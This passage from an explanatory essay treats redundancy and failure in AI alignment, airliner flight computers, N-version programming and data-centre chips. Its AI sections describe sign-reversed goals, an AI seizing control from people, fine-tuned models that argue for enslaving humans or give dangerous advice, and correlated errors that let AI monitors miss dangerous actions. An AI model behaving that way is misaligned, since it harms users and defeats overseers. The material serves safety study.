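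In the first form of this design, designers pick two excellent outcomes and score one 1, the other −1, and everything else 0. An AI that maximises the score pursues the first, and an AI that minimises it pursues the second. Armstrong added that this depends on which combinations of probabilities are possible. An ordinary future and a horrifying one both score 0, so a maximising AI would choose a 60% chance of the first excellent outcome and a 40% chance of horror over a 59% chance of that outcome and a 41% chance of ordinary life.

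The second form is more practical. U now measures how good the world is, from 0 to 1. X is a trivial feature of the world, such as the position of a switch, that the AI can freely set to 1 or −1. The AI maximises X × U. Suppose flourishing has a U of 1, extinction 0.9 and the worst outcome 0. The AI sets the switch to 1 and makes the world flourish, for a product of 1. If an error makes it minimise the product instead, it sets the switch to −1 and still makes the world flourish, for a product of −1. The worst outcome gives 0 either way, so neither AI would choose it.

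The method does not survive every error, however.

| Error | The AI now maximises | Switch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X × U | 1 | flourishing |
| Whole product reversed | −(X × U) | −1 | flourishing |
| U multiplied by −1 | X × (−U) | −1 | flourishing |
| Scale of U upside down | X × (1 − U) | 1 | worse than extinction |
| Whole product reversed while the switch is stuck at 1 | −U | 1 | worse than extinction |

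Armstrong's method does better than the decoy in the third row. A minus sign on one factor of a product has the same effect as a minus sign on the whole product, so this error cannot reverse only half of the goal, as it can when the goal is a sum.

The fourth row is more worrying because the error is easy to make. To get a score between 0 and 1, programmers often put a raw score z through the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This function has the property that

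σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z)

A minus sign on the raw score, one step earlier in the calculation, therefore reverses the scale. The method can protect against a misplaced minus sign in one line of code but not in the line next to it.

The last row requires the AI to have lost control of the switch. Anyone who can hold the switch at −1 can produce the worst outcome without changing the AI's goal, because an AI that maximises X × U will then maximise −U. Armstrong later suggested making X a historical fact, settled ten seconds after someone turns the system on. This prevents later tampering, but the AI cannot change X either, so a later reversal of the goal leads to the lowest value of U. The remedy is to assign 0, the lowest value of U, to extinction and everything worse, so that a reversed AI with X fixed at 1 gains nothing by causing anything worse than extinction.

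### An AI that does not represent fates worse than death

Yudkowsky's preferred solution goes further in the same direction. He advised the builders of early advanced AI never to give it a complete account of human values, and above all to leave out the parts that identify what people dislike more than death. The AI would carry out limited tasks instead. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, on Arbital, the website where Yudkowsky set out much of his theory, contrasts such an AI with a "Sovereign", which makes long-term plans and acts on its own initiative. The task-based AI does jobs that have an end, such as making a set quantity of a vaccine by a certain date, and asks its users whenever the instructions are unclear. It avoids any other effects on the world that its operators have not approved in advance.

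If this AI's goal reverses, it may try to change the world as much as possible, and that could easily kill everyone. But its goal doesn't distinguish death from something worse, so the AI lacks the information it would need to aim at the worst outcome. Yudkowsky argued that the same holds if an accident first deletes parts of the goal and then reverses the rest.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes three kinds of system along these lines. An oracle only answers questions. A known-algorithm AI changes itself little or not at all, so its designers know how it represents the world. A behaviourist genie may understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology but hardly models human minds. This last kind fits the principle best, since an AI that knows almost nothing about minds would struggle to aim at suffering.

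Yudkowsky later put the principle into a story about a more careful civilisation, and a reader reposted the passage as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. In the story, the separation is a backup in case other precautions fail to stop a cosmic ray from reversing the goal. An AI that maximises people's true values already has the information it needs to minimise them and "lacks only the putative desire" to do so.

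Two other principles on that list would make a reversal less harmful. One is to score outcomes from 0 to 1, with the AI's ordinary work covering most of that range, so that no disaster can count as enormously worse than a common failure. The other is for the AI to take the first adequate plan instead of looking for the best. After a reversal, such an AI would presumably stop at the first plan that was bad enough, which is unlikely to be the worst one possible. The list also includes difficulties with its principles. For example, an AI told to have as little impact as possible might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure that the patient died, so that the cure changed less.

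### Can a system learn what people want without learning what they dread?

One reader of Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* found it hard to imagine how a system could learn what people value without learning as much about what they disvalue. Value is mostly relative, so to find out whether someone values being free of pain, a system has to compare that state with pain.

Yudkowsky's article gives a partial answer for an AI that learns from examples labelled by people. The labellers can give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". In the first table, extinction and the worst outcome would then both score 0, and a reversed AI would be indifferent between them. It would not avoid the worst outcome, so the argument relies on that outcome being such a small share of possible outcomes that an AI is unlikely to reach it by chance. Yudkowsky also warned that a simple accident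 might recover the true V anyway. A network that has learned to score injury low and death lower could well score torture lower still by continuing the pattern.

Another reader objected that such an AI would not care if it had to choose between extinction and something worse. Nor would it help a severely ill person who was begging to die. The reader acknowledged that the importance of this depends on how often such choices come up. Let q be the chance that the AI alone has to choose between extinction and something worse, and suppose that it then picks the worse one half the time. Let p be the chance of a reversal that would otherwise lead to the worst outcome. Leaving out the bottom of the scale reduces the risk if

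q / 2 < p

q is tiny for a system that makes vaccines and asks its operators about anything unusual, but it might be large for an AI that runs the world for centuries. The objection is therefore strong against a permanent design, but Yudkowsky recommended this design only for early systems.

The same reader observed that blackmail and cosmic rays, the designers' reasons for removing the worst outcomes from the goal, would also be reasons for an AI to change its own goal. If so, an AI that starts with a complete V might remove the worst outcomes from it.

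A related approach leaves out values. Potham and Harms (2025) proposed AI whose only motive is to strengthen people's ability to guide and correct it. A sign error would make this AI try to take control away from people. It could do that by killing or imprisoning them, so it would be very dangerous, but it would have no interest in suffering as such.

Developers of language models, by contrast, train them on text that includes histories and novels about torture, so the models do not lack this information. For these models, the principle can at most concern how easily that knowledge becomes a motive.

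### How close bad behaviour lies in present models

A language model has no line of code for "V", and finding where it stores anything like a goal is a separate problem. But researchers can measure how much extra training it takes to turn a well-behaved model into a badly behaved one.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned ethics or people. They then asked the model ordinary open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of the answers were misaligned. For instance, the model argued that AIs should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions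 that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

A comparison model trained on secure code stayed normal. So did one trained on the same insecure code when the users in the examples said they needed it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not the cause. A natural explanation is that training made the model more like an assistant that would secretly sabotage a user, and that such an assistant is also malicious in other ways.

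Later experiments support this explanation. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports instead of code. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model and found a pattern of activity that was strongest in text quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern produced bad answers in a normal model, and weakening it reduced them in a misaligned one. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore the misaligned model.

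Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why the damage spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, they tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. Ordinary training on the bad advice kept changing the model's behavior on other subjects too. To keep the change narrow, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on those subjects. The broad change fitted the training examples more efficiently than the narrow one, and it was more stable when they disturbed the model slightly.

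Yudkowsky's worry about closeness therefore has some support. A model that can tell good conduct from bad needs only a little training to move toward the bad, and this can happen unintentionally. But the resulting model was far from maximising −V. Even on the selected questions, only about one answer in five was misaligned, and those answers sounded more like a film villain than a search for the worst possible outcome. A little more training was also enough to reverse the change.

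### Why retraining is different from a random fault

Each training step changes many of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in a combination calculated to make the training examples more likely. A random fault has no such guidance. In a space with d dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves only about 1/√d in any particular direction. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with about 32 billion weights, and the square root of 32 billion is about 179,000. A random change to all the weights would thus have to be roughly 179,000 times as long as a perfectly aimed one to get equally far toward misalignment, and it would almost certainly ruin the model first.

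This calculation is limited because many directions may lead to bad behaviour, and a hardware fault can change one weight drastically instead of changing all of them slightly. But it suggests that a corruption of the training process is more likely to produce a coherent bad model than random damage to a finished one. If someone loads the wrong file, or swaps the columns for preferred and rejected answers, the training program will make the coordinated changes to the weights. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues, the harmful and harmless sets of insecure code differed only in what the users had said they wanted. A script that dropped the users' explanations while preparing the data could turn the harmless set into something close to the harmful one without changing any of the code.

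## Redundant flight computers: Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230

A goal with nothing terrible at the bottom of its scale limits the harm once a corruption has taken over a whole system. Airliner designers try to stop a corruption before it gets that far. They install several computers or sensors for the same job, so that the working ones can overrule a faulty one. A cosmic ray, a worn chip and a loose connection can all make one value disagree with the others, so this method can work even if nobody knows the cause. Even so, on two Airbus flights, in 2008 and 2025, the nose dropped without any command from the pilots, and people were hurt.

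### Three units and a vote

In triple redundancy, three units do the same calculation, and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. The voter can be a circuit or a few lines of software. Let r be the chance that one unit works correctly throughout a flight, and suppose that the units fail independently. All three work with probability r³. Exactly two work with probability 3r²(1 − r), because any of the three can be the one that fails. The system works in both cases, so its reliability is

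R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³

If each unit fails once in 1,000 flights, r is 0.999 and R is about 0.999997, so the system fails about 3 times in a million flights. If q is the chance that a unit fails, the chance that the system fails is 3q² − 2q³. This is roughly 3q² when q is small, because there are three possible pairs of failing units and each pair fails with probability q². If every unit fails a tenth as often, the system therefore fails about a hundredth as often.

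Voting helps only if each unit's reliability, r, is above 0.5. If r is 0.5, R is also 0.5, and if r is 0.4, R falls to 0.35. The formula also assumes that the voter never fails.

### Failures that hit every unit

A common-cause failure is one fault or mistake that makes several redundant units fail at once. Three computers might share a power supply, a cooling fan or a programming mistake. If 1% of unit failures hit all three units together, the chance of such a failure is 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 10 in a million. Separate failures still add about 3 in a million, so common-cause failures make up more than three quarters of the total.

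The table shows failures per million flights for several arrangements. Each unit fails once in 1,000 flights except in the last row.

| Arrangement | Separate failures | Shared failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Three units, nothing shared | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Three units, 1% shared | 2.9 | 10 | 12.9 |
| Five units, 1% shared | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| Three units, 1% shared, each ten times as reliable | 0.03 | 1 | 1.03 |

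Going from three units to five removes nearly all of the separate failures but barely changes the total. If c is the share of failures that hit every unit, adding units can't make the system more than 1/c times as reliable as a single unit, which here is 100 times.

A system of three units fails with a probability of about 3q² + cq, where q is the probability that one unit fails and c is the share of its failures that are shared with other units. So shared failures cause most system failures whenever c is greater than 3q. That threshold is 0.3% for units that fail once in 1,000 flights, and 3 in a million for units that fail once in a million flights. More reliable units lower the threshold and also make c harder to measure, because there are fewer failures to count.

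### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The Airbus A330 had three air data inertial reference units, which supply the flight computers with measurements such as speed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls, so the flight computers push the nose down when the angle gets dangerously high.

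The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated the flight for three years. According to its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the three units began to send out spikes, or brief false values, on all its measurements. Two minutes later the flight computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the aircraft reached 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 650 feet. At least 60 passengers had their seat belts unfastened, and almost everyone who wasn't strapped in was thrown against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The pilots diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed safely.

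The other two units worked normally for the whole flight, which should have been enough for the system to survive according to the formula for triple redundancy. The weakness was in the rule the flight computers used to combine the three values.

When all three angles agreed, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2. When unit 1 or unit 2 differed greatly from the other two, the computers ignored the live values and used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against a single spike, which ended within the 1.2 seconds. But a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first would arrive just as the computers went back to live values. The next table shows the sequence with invented angles.

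| Time after the first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Angle the computers use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° (average of units 1 and 2) |
| 0 seconds | 50° | 2° | 2° | 2° (stored value) |
| 0.6 seconds | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° (stored value) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50° | 2° | 2° | 26° (average of units 1 and 2) |

An angle of 26 degrees would mean the aircraft was about to stall, so the computers lowered the nose. A voter that always took the middle of the three values would have used 2 degrees throughout. Airbus kept the average when it later redesigned the rule, so it presumably had good reasons to prefer the average in normal flight.

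Airbus developed the flight control system in 1991 and 1992. Its engineers reviewed one another's work, assessed the system's safety, and ran tests and simulations, but they did not fully consider the effect of frequent spikes from one unit. The rule was therefore flawed from the start, though the flaw could do no harm by itself. In the two-term formula for risk, the flaw raised S, the chance that a later fault would get past the safeguards.

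The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. If the effect had been catastrophic, a rate of one in 28 million hours would have been about 36 times the limit of one in a billion hours, although a single event gives only a rough estimate. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that this fault could have led to anything worse. It therefore classed the effect as "hazardous", a category with a more lenient limit, and found that the design still met that limit after the accident, which injured 119 people.

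### A trigger that nobody identified

Many of the spikes arose when the faulty unit attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, so it might send out an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. It marked the false air data as valid and sent no fault message. The unit had built-in tests for almost every problem its designers could think of, but none for this one. It worked normally after being switched off and on again, so it could easily have passed a routine check after the flight.

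This behaviour is known to have occurred three times in over 128 million hours of operation. Two cases involved the same unit on the same aircraft, in 2006 and 2008, and the third involved another unit on a different Qantas A330. Only flight 72 pitched down. The ATSB concluded that a rare trigger had probably combined with a slight hardware weakness in a small number of units.

The Qantas 72 investigators could not identify the trigger. They considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including signals from a naval communication station near Learmonth, and judged each unlikely. They had too little evidence to judge the remaining possibility, that a high-energy particle had struck a chip.

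The maker of the unit could do little to redesign it without knowing how it had failed, so it planned a better built-in test instead. Airbus had an easier task, because the flight computers only had to reject bad data, whatever the source. Eight days after the accident, Airbus told pilots how to switch off a unit that behaved this way. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the new software, which has no 1.2-second hold and ignores a source for the rest of the flight if its angle is inconsistent over time. Qantas had an interim version on all its A330s by November 2009.

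### JetBlue 1230

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose suddenly dropped. The Airbus A320 lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports. The drop of 14,500 feet in five minutes described in some early accounts was presumably part of the descent to Tampa.

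JetBlue told the US aviation authority, the FAA, that flight data pointed to one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. These computers move surfaces on the tail and wings that pitch and roll the aircraft. Mechanics replaced the suspect computer, and the system then passed its test. The NTSB said in an early statement, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, that the uncontrolled descent lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switch between the ELACs. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the flight path.

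Four weeks later, Airbus sent airlines an urgent alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025). Airbus told them to replace software version L104 on one model of the computer, ELAC B, with the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. It warned that, in the worst case, L104 could let the elevators move by themselves with enough force to exceed the aircraft's strength. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA made the change compulsory the same day.

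The order covered around 6,000 aircraft, about half the world's A320-family aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Mechanics loaded the old software onto the existing computers where possible and had to replace the computers on other aircraft. Airbus estimated the work would take three hours per aircraft. An aircraft away from its maintenance base could make up to three flights without passengers to get there.

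The alert required airlines to change both ELACs. If L104 had a weakness, both computers on an aircraft had it, as did thousands of other aircraft. But a particle that hit one computer would leave the other working, so redundancy should have contained the fault. If the nose dropped while control was passing from one ELAC to the other, the weak point was similar to the one on Qantas 72, where the aircraft also had enough working units but the process for handling a faulty one did not stop the fault from affecting the flight.

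### An update meant to prevent accidents

L104 was itself a safety improvement. The A320's flight computers normally prevent pilots from pitching the aircraft up so steeply that it stalls, but these protections are lost after certain equipment failures. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) offered L104 as a way to keep more of the protections. On most models, it added a limit on the nose-up angle that applied even after the usual protections were lost. It also kept the protections active after both yaw dampers, which steady the aircraft's side-to-side motion, had failed.

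The update was part of a programme that goes beyond what regulations require. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) lists loss of control in flight among the three types of accident that together made up 68% of fatal airline accidents from 2005 to 2025. Airbus also reports that the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 90% lower on aircraft with these computerised protections, so extending them to more situations was a sensible goal.

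The JetBlue aircraft dated from 2005 and its type had been certified long before that, so the original certification could not have covered the later software update. Approval of the update had to cover both the new functions and their effect on everything that already worked. Airbus found that earlier versions of the ELAC B software did not have the vulnerability.

Going back to L103+ also removed the new protections. This loss was probably small, because the protections mattered only after other failures, while the weakness in L104 could affect an aircraft that was otherwise fine. L103+ also had a service record that held whether or not anyone's explanation of the accident was right.

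### What is known about the cause

The NTSB has confirmed the pitch-down, the injuries and the loss of height, but it is still investigating and has not determined the cause. On the cause, it reports only that Airbus, in a preliminary assessment, identified "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor". NTSB investigators were present when Thales, the French company that makes the computers, examined both ELACs. The investigators are also looking at other components, which went to their own manufacturers for testing.

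EASA has been equally cautious. It published a draft of its final order in April 2026 and issued the order, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), on 8 July. The order keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft, but airlines may now install later Airbus-approved computers as well as those with L103+. EASA calls a malfunction of the ELAC a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation.

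The radiation explanation comes from Airbus, which said in a public statement on the day of the alert that its analysis of the incident had revealed that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls (Airbus, 2025). The alert to airlines referred to solar flares. The explanation combines two claims, that L104 was vulnerable to radiation and that radiation caused the drop on 30 October. Airbus could show the vulnerability by studying the software and testing the computer. To show the cause, it would need evidence about that flight, and it has not published any.

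Satellite measurements also cast doubt on the claim about solar radiation. Aviation's Week in Charts (2025), an industry newsletter, found that unusually few protons were arriving from the Sun on 30 October and that there had been no solar storm in the week before. The most intense storm since October 2024 arrived between 11 and 13 November, while the affected aircraft were still flying with L104. The newsletter reports no known upsets during that storm, but notes that its writers aren't astrophysicists and might have missed something.

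The quiet Sun on 30 October is good evidence against a solar storm as the cause. The lack of upsets during the November storm is much weaker evidence. Suppose 3,000 aircraft had flown with L104 for eight hours a day in the year before the incident. They would have logged nearly 9 million hours, with one known upset. At that rate, 6,000 aircraft flying about 96,000 hours during two days of the storm would have had about 0.01 upsets. Even if the storm made upsets ten times as likely, the expected number would have been about 0.1.

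Cosmic rays from outside the solar system constantly strike the atmosphere and produce showers of neutrons at cruising altitude, so a particle could have flipped a bit without a solar storm. A quiet Sun is therefore evidence against Airbus's public explanation, but hardly any evidence against a particle strike in general. As with the Schaerbeek votes, such a flip might leave no trace for investigators.

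The difference between solar and cosmic particles hardly matters for the remedy, because going back to L103+ removes any fault that depends on L104, whatever triggers it. The remedy would be inadequate only if the fault lay elsewhere, for example in another component that sent the ELAC bad data.

### What L104 might have lacked

Three days after the alert, Dewi Daniels, a software engineer who helped write the main standard for aviation software, proposed a more specific explanation on a mailing list for safety engineers. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Daniels (2025) guessed that L104 had added a new function without protecting the data the function depended on. In a later article, *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) added that the other channel, the parallel computation that should check the result, might not have cross-checked the new function.

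This would explain why older versions were safe on the same hardware, and it fits the NTSB's reference to software design. But Daniels had no inside information and called his explanation a guess. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist on the same mailing list, wrote that Thales had reportedly told Reuters it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question. Ladkin thought people were astonished that the developers had got the system right and then got it wrong when they developed it further.

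Daniels also argued that an upset so soon after the update suggests that particle strikes are fairly common and that most designs withstand them. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Airbus was already offering L104 early in 2024. On the rough figures above, the fleet might have flown millions of hours before the upset, far more than anyone could test in advance.

### Aviation's rules on particle strikes

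Regulators had dealt with this hazard for years before L104. They use the term single-event effect for any change or failure that one particle causes in an electronic device. Soft errors, which include the bit flips called single-event upsets, are temporary, while hard errors permanently damage the chip.

Daniels lists the main guidance. EASA has a 2018 certification memorandum on how to consider such effects in aircraft equipment, as well as a safety bulletin. The FAA published a report on protective techniques in 2016. A 2011 document explaining the software standard includes a discussion paper with about thirty techniques.

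The first defence is redundancy in the system as a whole, since one particle should affect only one channel. Airliners also typically have error-correcting memory, but it does not protect the registers and caches inside the processor. Radiation-hardened chips are common in spacecraft, but they are bigger, heavier and slower and need more power, and airliners do not use them.

Software can provide another layer of defence. Some of the techniques are simple:

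- The program repeats a calculation, so that a temporary error shows up as a difference between the results.
- It regularly computes a checksum, a short number derived from the contents of a block of memory, and compares it with the expected value.
- A watchdog timer restarts the computer if the program stops reporting that it is running.
- The program writes important settings to the hardware again and again instead of assuming that they have stayed the same.
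- Programmers avoid tests for exact equality.

The last rule can prevent a bit flip from making a loop run forever. Suppose a loop should stop when a counter equals 100, and a bit flip changes the counter from 50 to 114. The counter has skipped 100, so the loop may never end. If the loop instead stops at 100 or more, it ends at once.

Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380 in the early 2000s. The system was already redundant, but EASA also required protection in the software. The team identified the critical data and applied triple redundancy to it, storing three copies of each item, one with every bit inverted. If one copy changed, the program could detect the change and restore the value from the others. The inverted copy presumably helps against a fault that fills a whole area of memory with zeros, since three identical copies would all become zero and still agree.

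The system also counted the corruptions it found. Daniels suspected they were quite frequent at cruising altitude but had not seen the figures. Such records would show how often particles strike even when the safeguards work and nobody on board notices.

All of this works only if the list of critical data is complete. A new function adds new data, so engineers have to repeat the analysis for every update. If Daniels's guess is right, the developers of L104 knew the techniques and had applied them to the rest of the system, but missed something new.

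### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Two computers running the same software share all of its mistakes. A natural remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification and the programs vote. If the teams make different mistakes, the formula for triple redundancy applies to software as well as hardware.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment and repeats it with AI. Twenty-seven students at two universities, without communicating with one another, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a reference program. Several programs failed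 on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis found that a few kinds of mistake, especially in certain geometric calculations, caused most of these shared failures.

The students had not copied from each other, so why did they fail together? Some inputs are simply harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had worked out the consequences in theory. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. If two programs come from separate teams, the chance that both fail on that input is θ². The average over all inputs is

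P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent, and the variance measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. Unless every input is equally hard, two programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never meet.

For example, suppose programs fail on one input in 1,000 on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on one input in a million. Suppose instead that 99% of inputs cause no failures and each program fails on a tenth of the remaining 1%. The average failure rate is the same, but two programs now fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

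Ron and colleagues replaced the students with AI coding agents. They combined 23 language models and five agent systems with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the same 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from ambiguous or particularly hard parts of the specification, and they appeared across different languages and agent systems.

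Voting still reduced failures. The team tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. On average, a single program failed 387 times in a million and a group of three failed 131 times. About 68% of the groups never failed, although by the 3/n rule one of these groups could still have a true failure rate of up to 3 in a million.

Voting would have helped far more if the units had failed independently. For a failure rate of 387 in a million, the formula for independent units, 3q², gives about 0.45 failures in a million, a reduction of more than 800 times. The actual average was 131, nearly 300 times as many, so voting cut failures only to a third. A designer who wants a better program should probably take that improvement, but a regulator should refuse to accept a failure rate based on independence.

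### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another, often from a different company, hoping the checker will catch errors the other missed. Several recent studies have measured how much the models' errors overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection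 between them. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore poor evidence that their errors are independent.

Shared errors can make a vote less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

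A panel of AI judges also provides less information than its size suggests. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation (φ) of 0.391. The formula gives n = 9 / 4.13, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so adding more similar judges could never make the panel equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if the models erred independently.

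Correlation between pairs still leaves out something important, as Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved. Suppose that three models each get half of all questions wrong, and that each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, exactly as independence predicts. This could happen in two quite different ways:

| How errors fall | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
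| No model is wrong on a quarter of questions, and exactly two are wrong on the rest | never | 75% |
| All three are wrong on a quarter of questions, and exactly one is wrong on the rest | 25% | 25% |

The two groups have identical pairwise figures, but the first always has at least one model that answers correctly, while in the second every model is wrong on a quarter of questions. Which group is better depends on the rule for combining answers. A majority vote is right more often with the second group. If the models are monitors and any one of them can stop a dangerous action, the first group catches every case and the second misses a quarter. Letting any model stop an action also causes more false alarms, because a mistake by one model is enough to raise one.

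Chen then found that all 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. No vote or other method of choosing among their answers could therefore be right on more than 94.8% of the problems. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that adding models gives less protection than the pairwise correlations imply.

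Choosing models from different families might seem the obvious improvement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on 15 open models. They gave pairs of models the same false statements and counted how often both accepted them. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a false statement with probability

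p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independence predicts, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Gorbett and colleagues compared families using probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. With one type of probe, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models made so many errors that many would have overlapped even if they were independent, so a checker's accuracy mattered more than whether it came from another family.

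Correlation matters more when errors are rare. Suppose each model is wrong once in 1,000 times. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in a million times. With a correlation of 0.26, the formula gives about 261 in a million, and with 0.36 about 361. Almost all of the risk now comes from the correlation, which plays the same role as the 1% of shared failures in the example of the three flight units. It is unknown whether the measured correlations apply to such rare errors, because they come from questions that the models often get wrong. But even a correlation of 0.01 would make joint failures about 11 times as frequent as they would be if errors were independent, and showing that the correlation is lower than that would take a very large number of tests.

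## Processors that pass their tests and later compute wrong answers

Airliners carry several computers for each critical job, but most servers in a data centre do each calculation once, so there is no second result to check it against. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Harish Dixit and colleagues at Meta described a program that decompressed files. It first calculated the size of each file and skipped any file with a size of zero. One core (an independent computing unit on a processor) calculated the whole part of 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156. The program therefore treated some files as empty and never wrote them out, and they went missing from a database. The core raised no error signal, and it correctly calculated the whole part of 1.1 to the power 52 as 142.

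In the same year, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported in *Cores that don't count* that they found a few unreliable cores for every several thousand machines. One of these cores encrypted files incorrectly, but its decryption reversed the error. It would therefore have passed a test that encrypted and decrypted a file on the same core, even though any other core that tried to decrypt the file got gibberish.

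Two years later, *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), by Shaobu Wang and colleagues, reported that about 3.6 in 10,000 processors produced silent errors, among more than a million at Alibaba. The rate may be higher for the chips that train AI models. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, which summarises engineering reports, Meta sees about one such fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for errors caused by cosmic rays. If those figures are right, defective and worn chips are a much bigger problem in data centres than cosmic rays.

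### Why factory tests miss these faults

At each tick of a chip's clock, its circuits store whatever signals have reached them. If a weak transistor passes a signal on too slowly, the signal misses the tick and the circuit stores a wrong value. This happens only when the numbers in the calculation send a signal through that transistor, and it can also depend on the temperature, voltage and clock speed. A factory test that uses other numbers, or runs on a cooler chip, may find nothing wrong.

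*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces lasting faults of this kind to three sources. Some defects exist from the start and escape the factory's tests. Some weak parts fail early in the chip's life under the stress of real work. Wear gradually damages sound parts.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training, at TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The researchers trained the same small language model on this GPU 50 times with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one run in 50.

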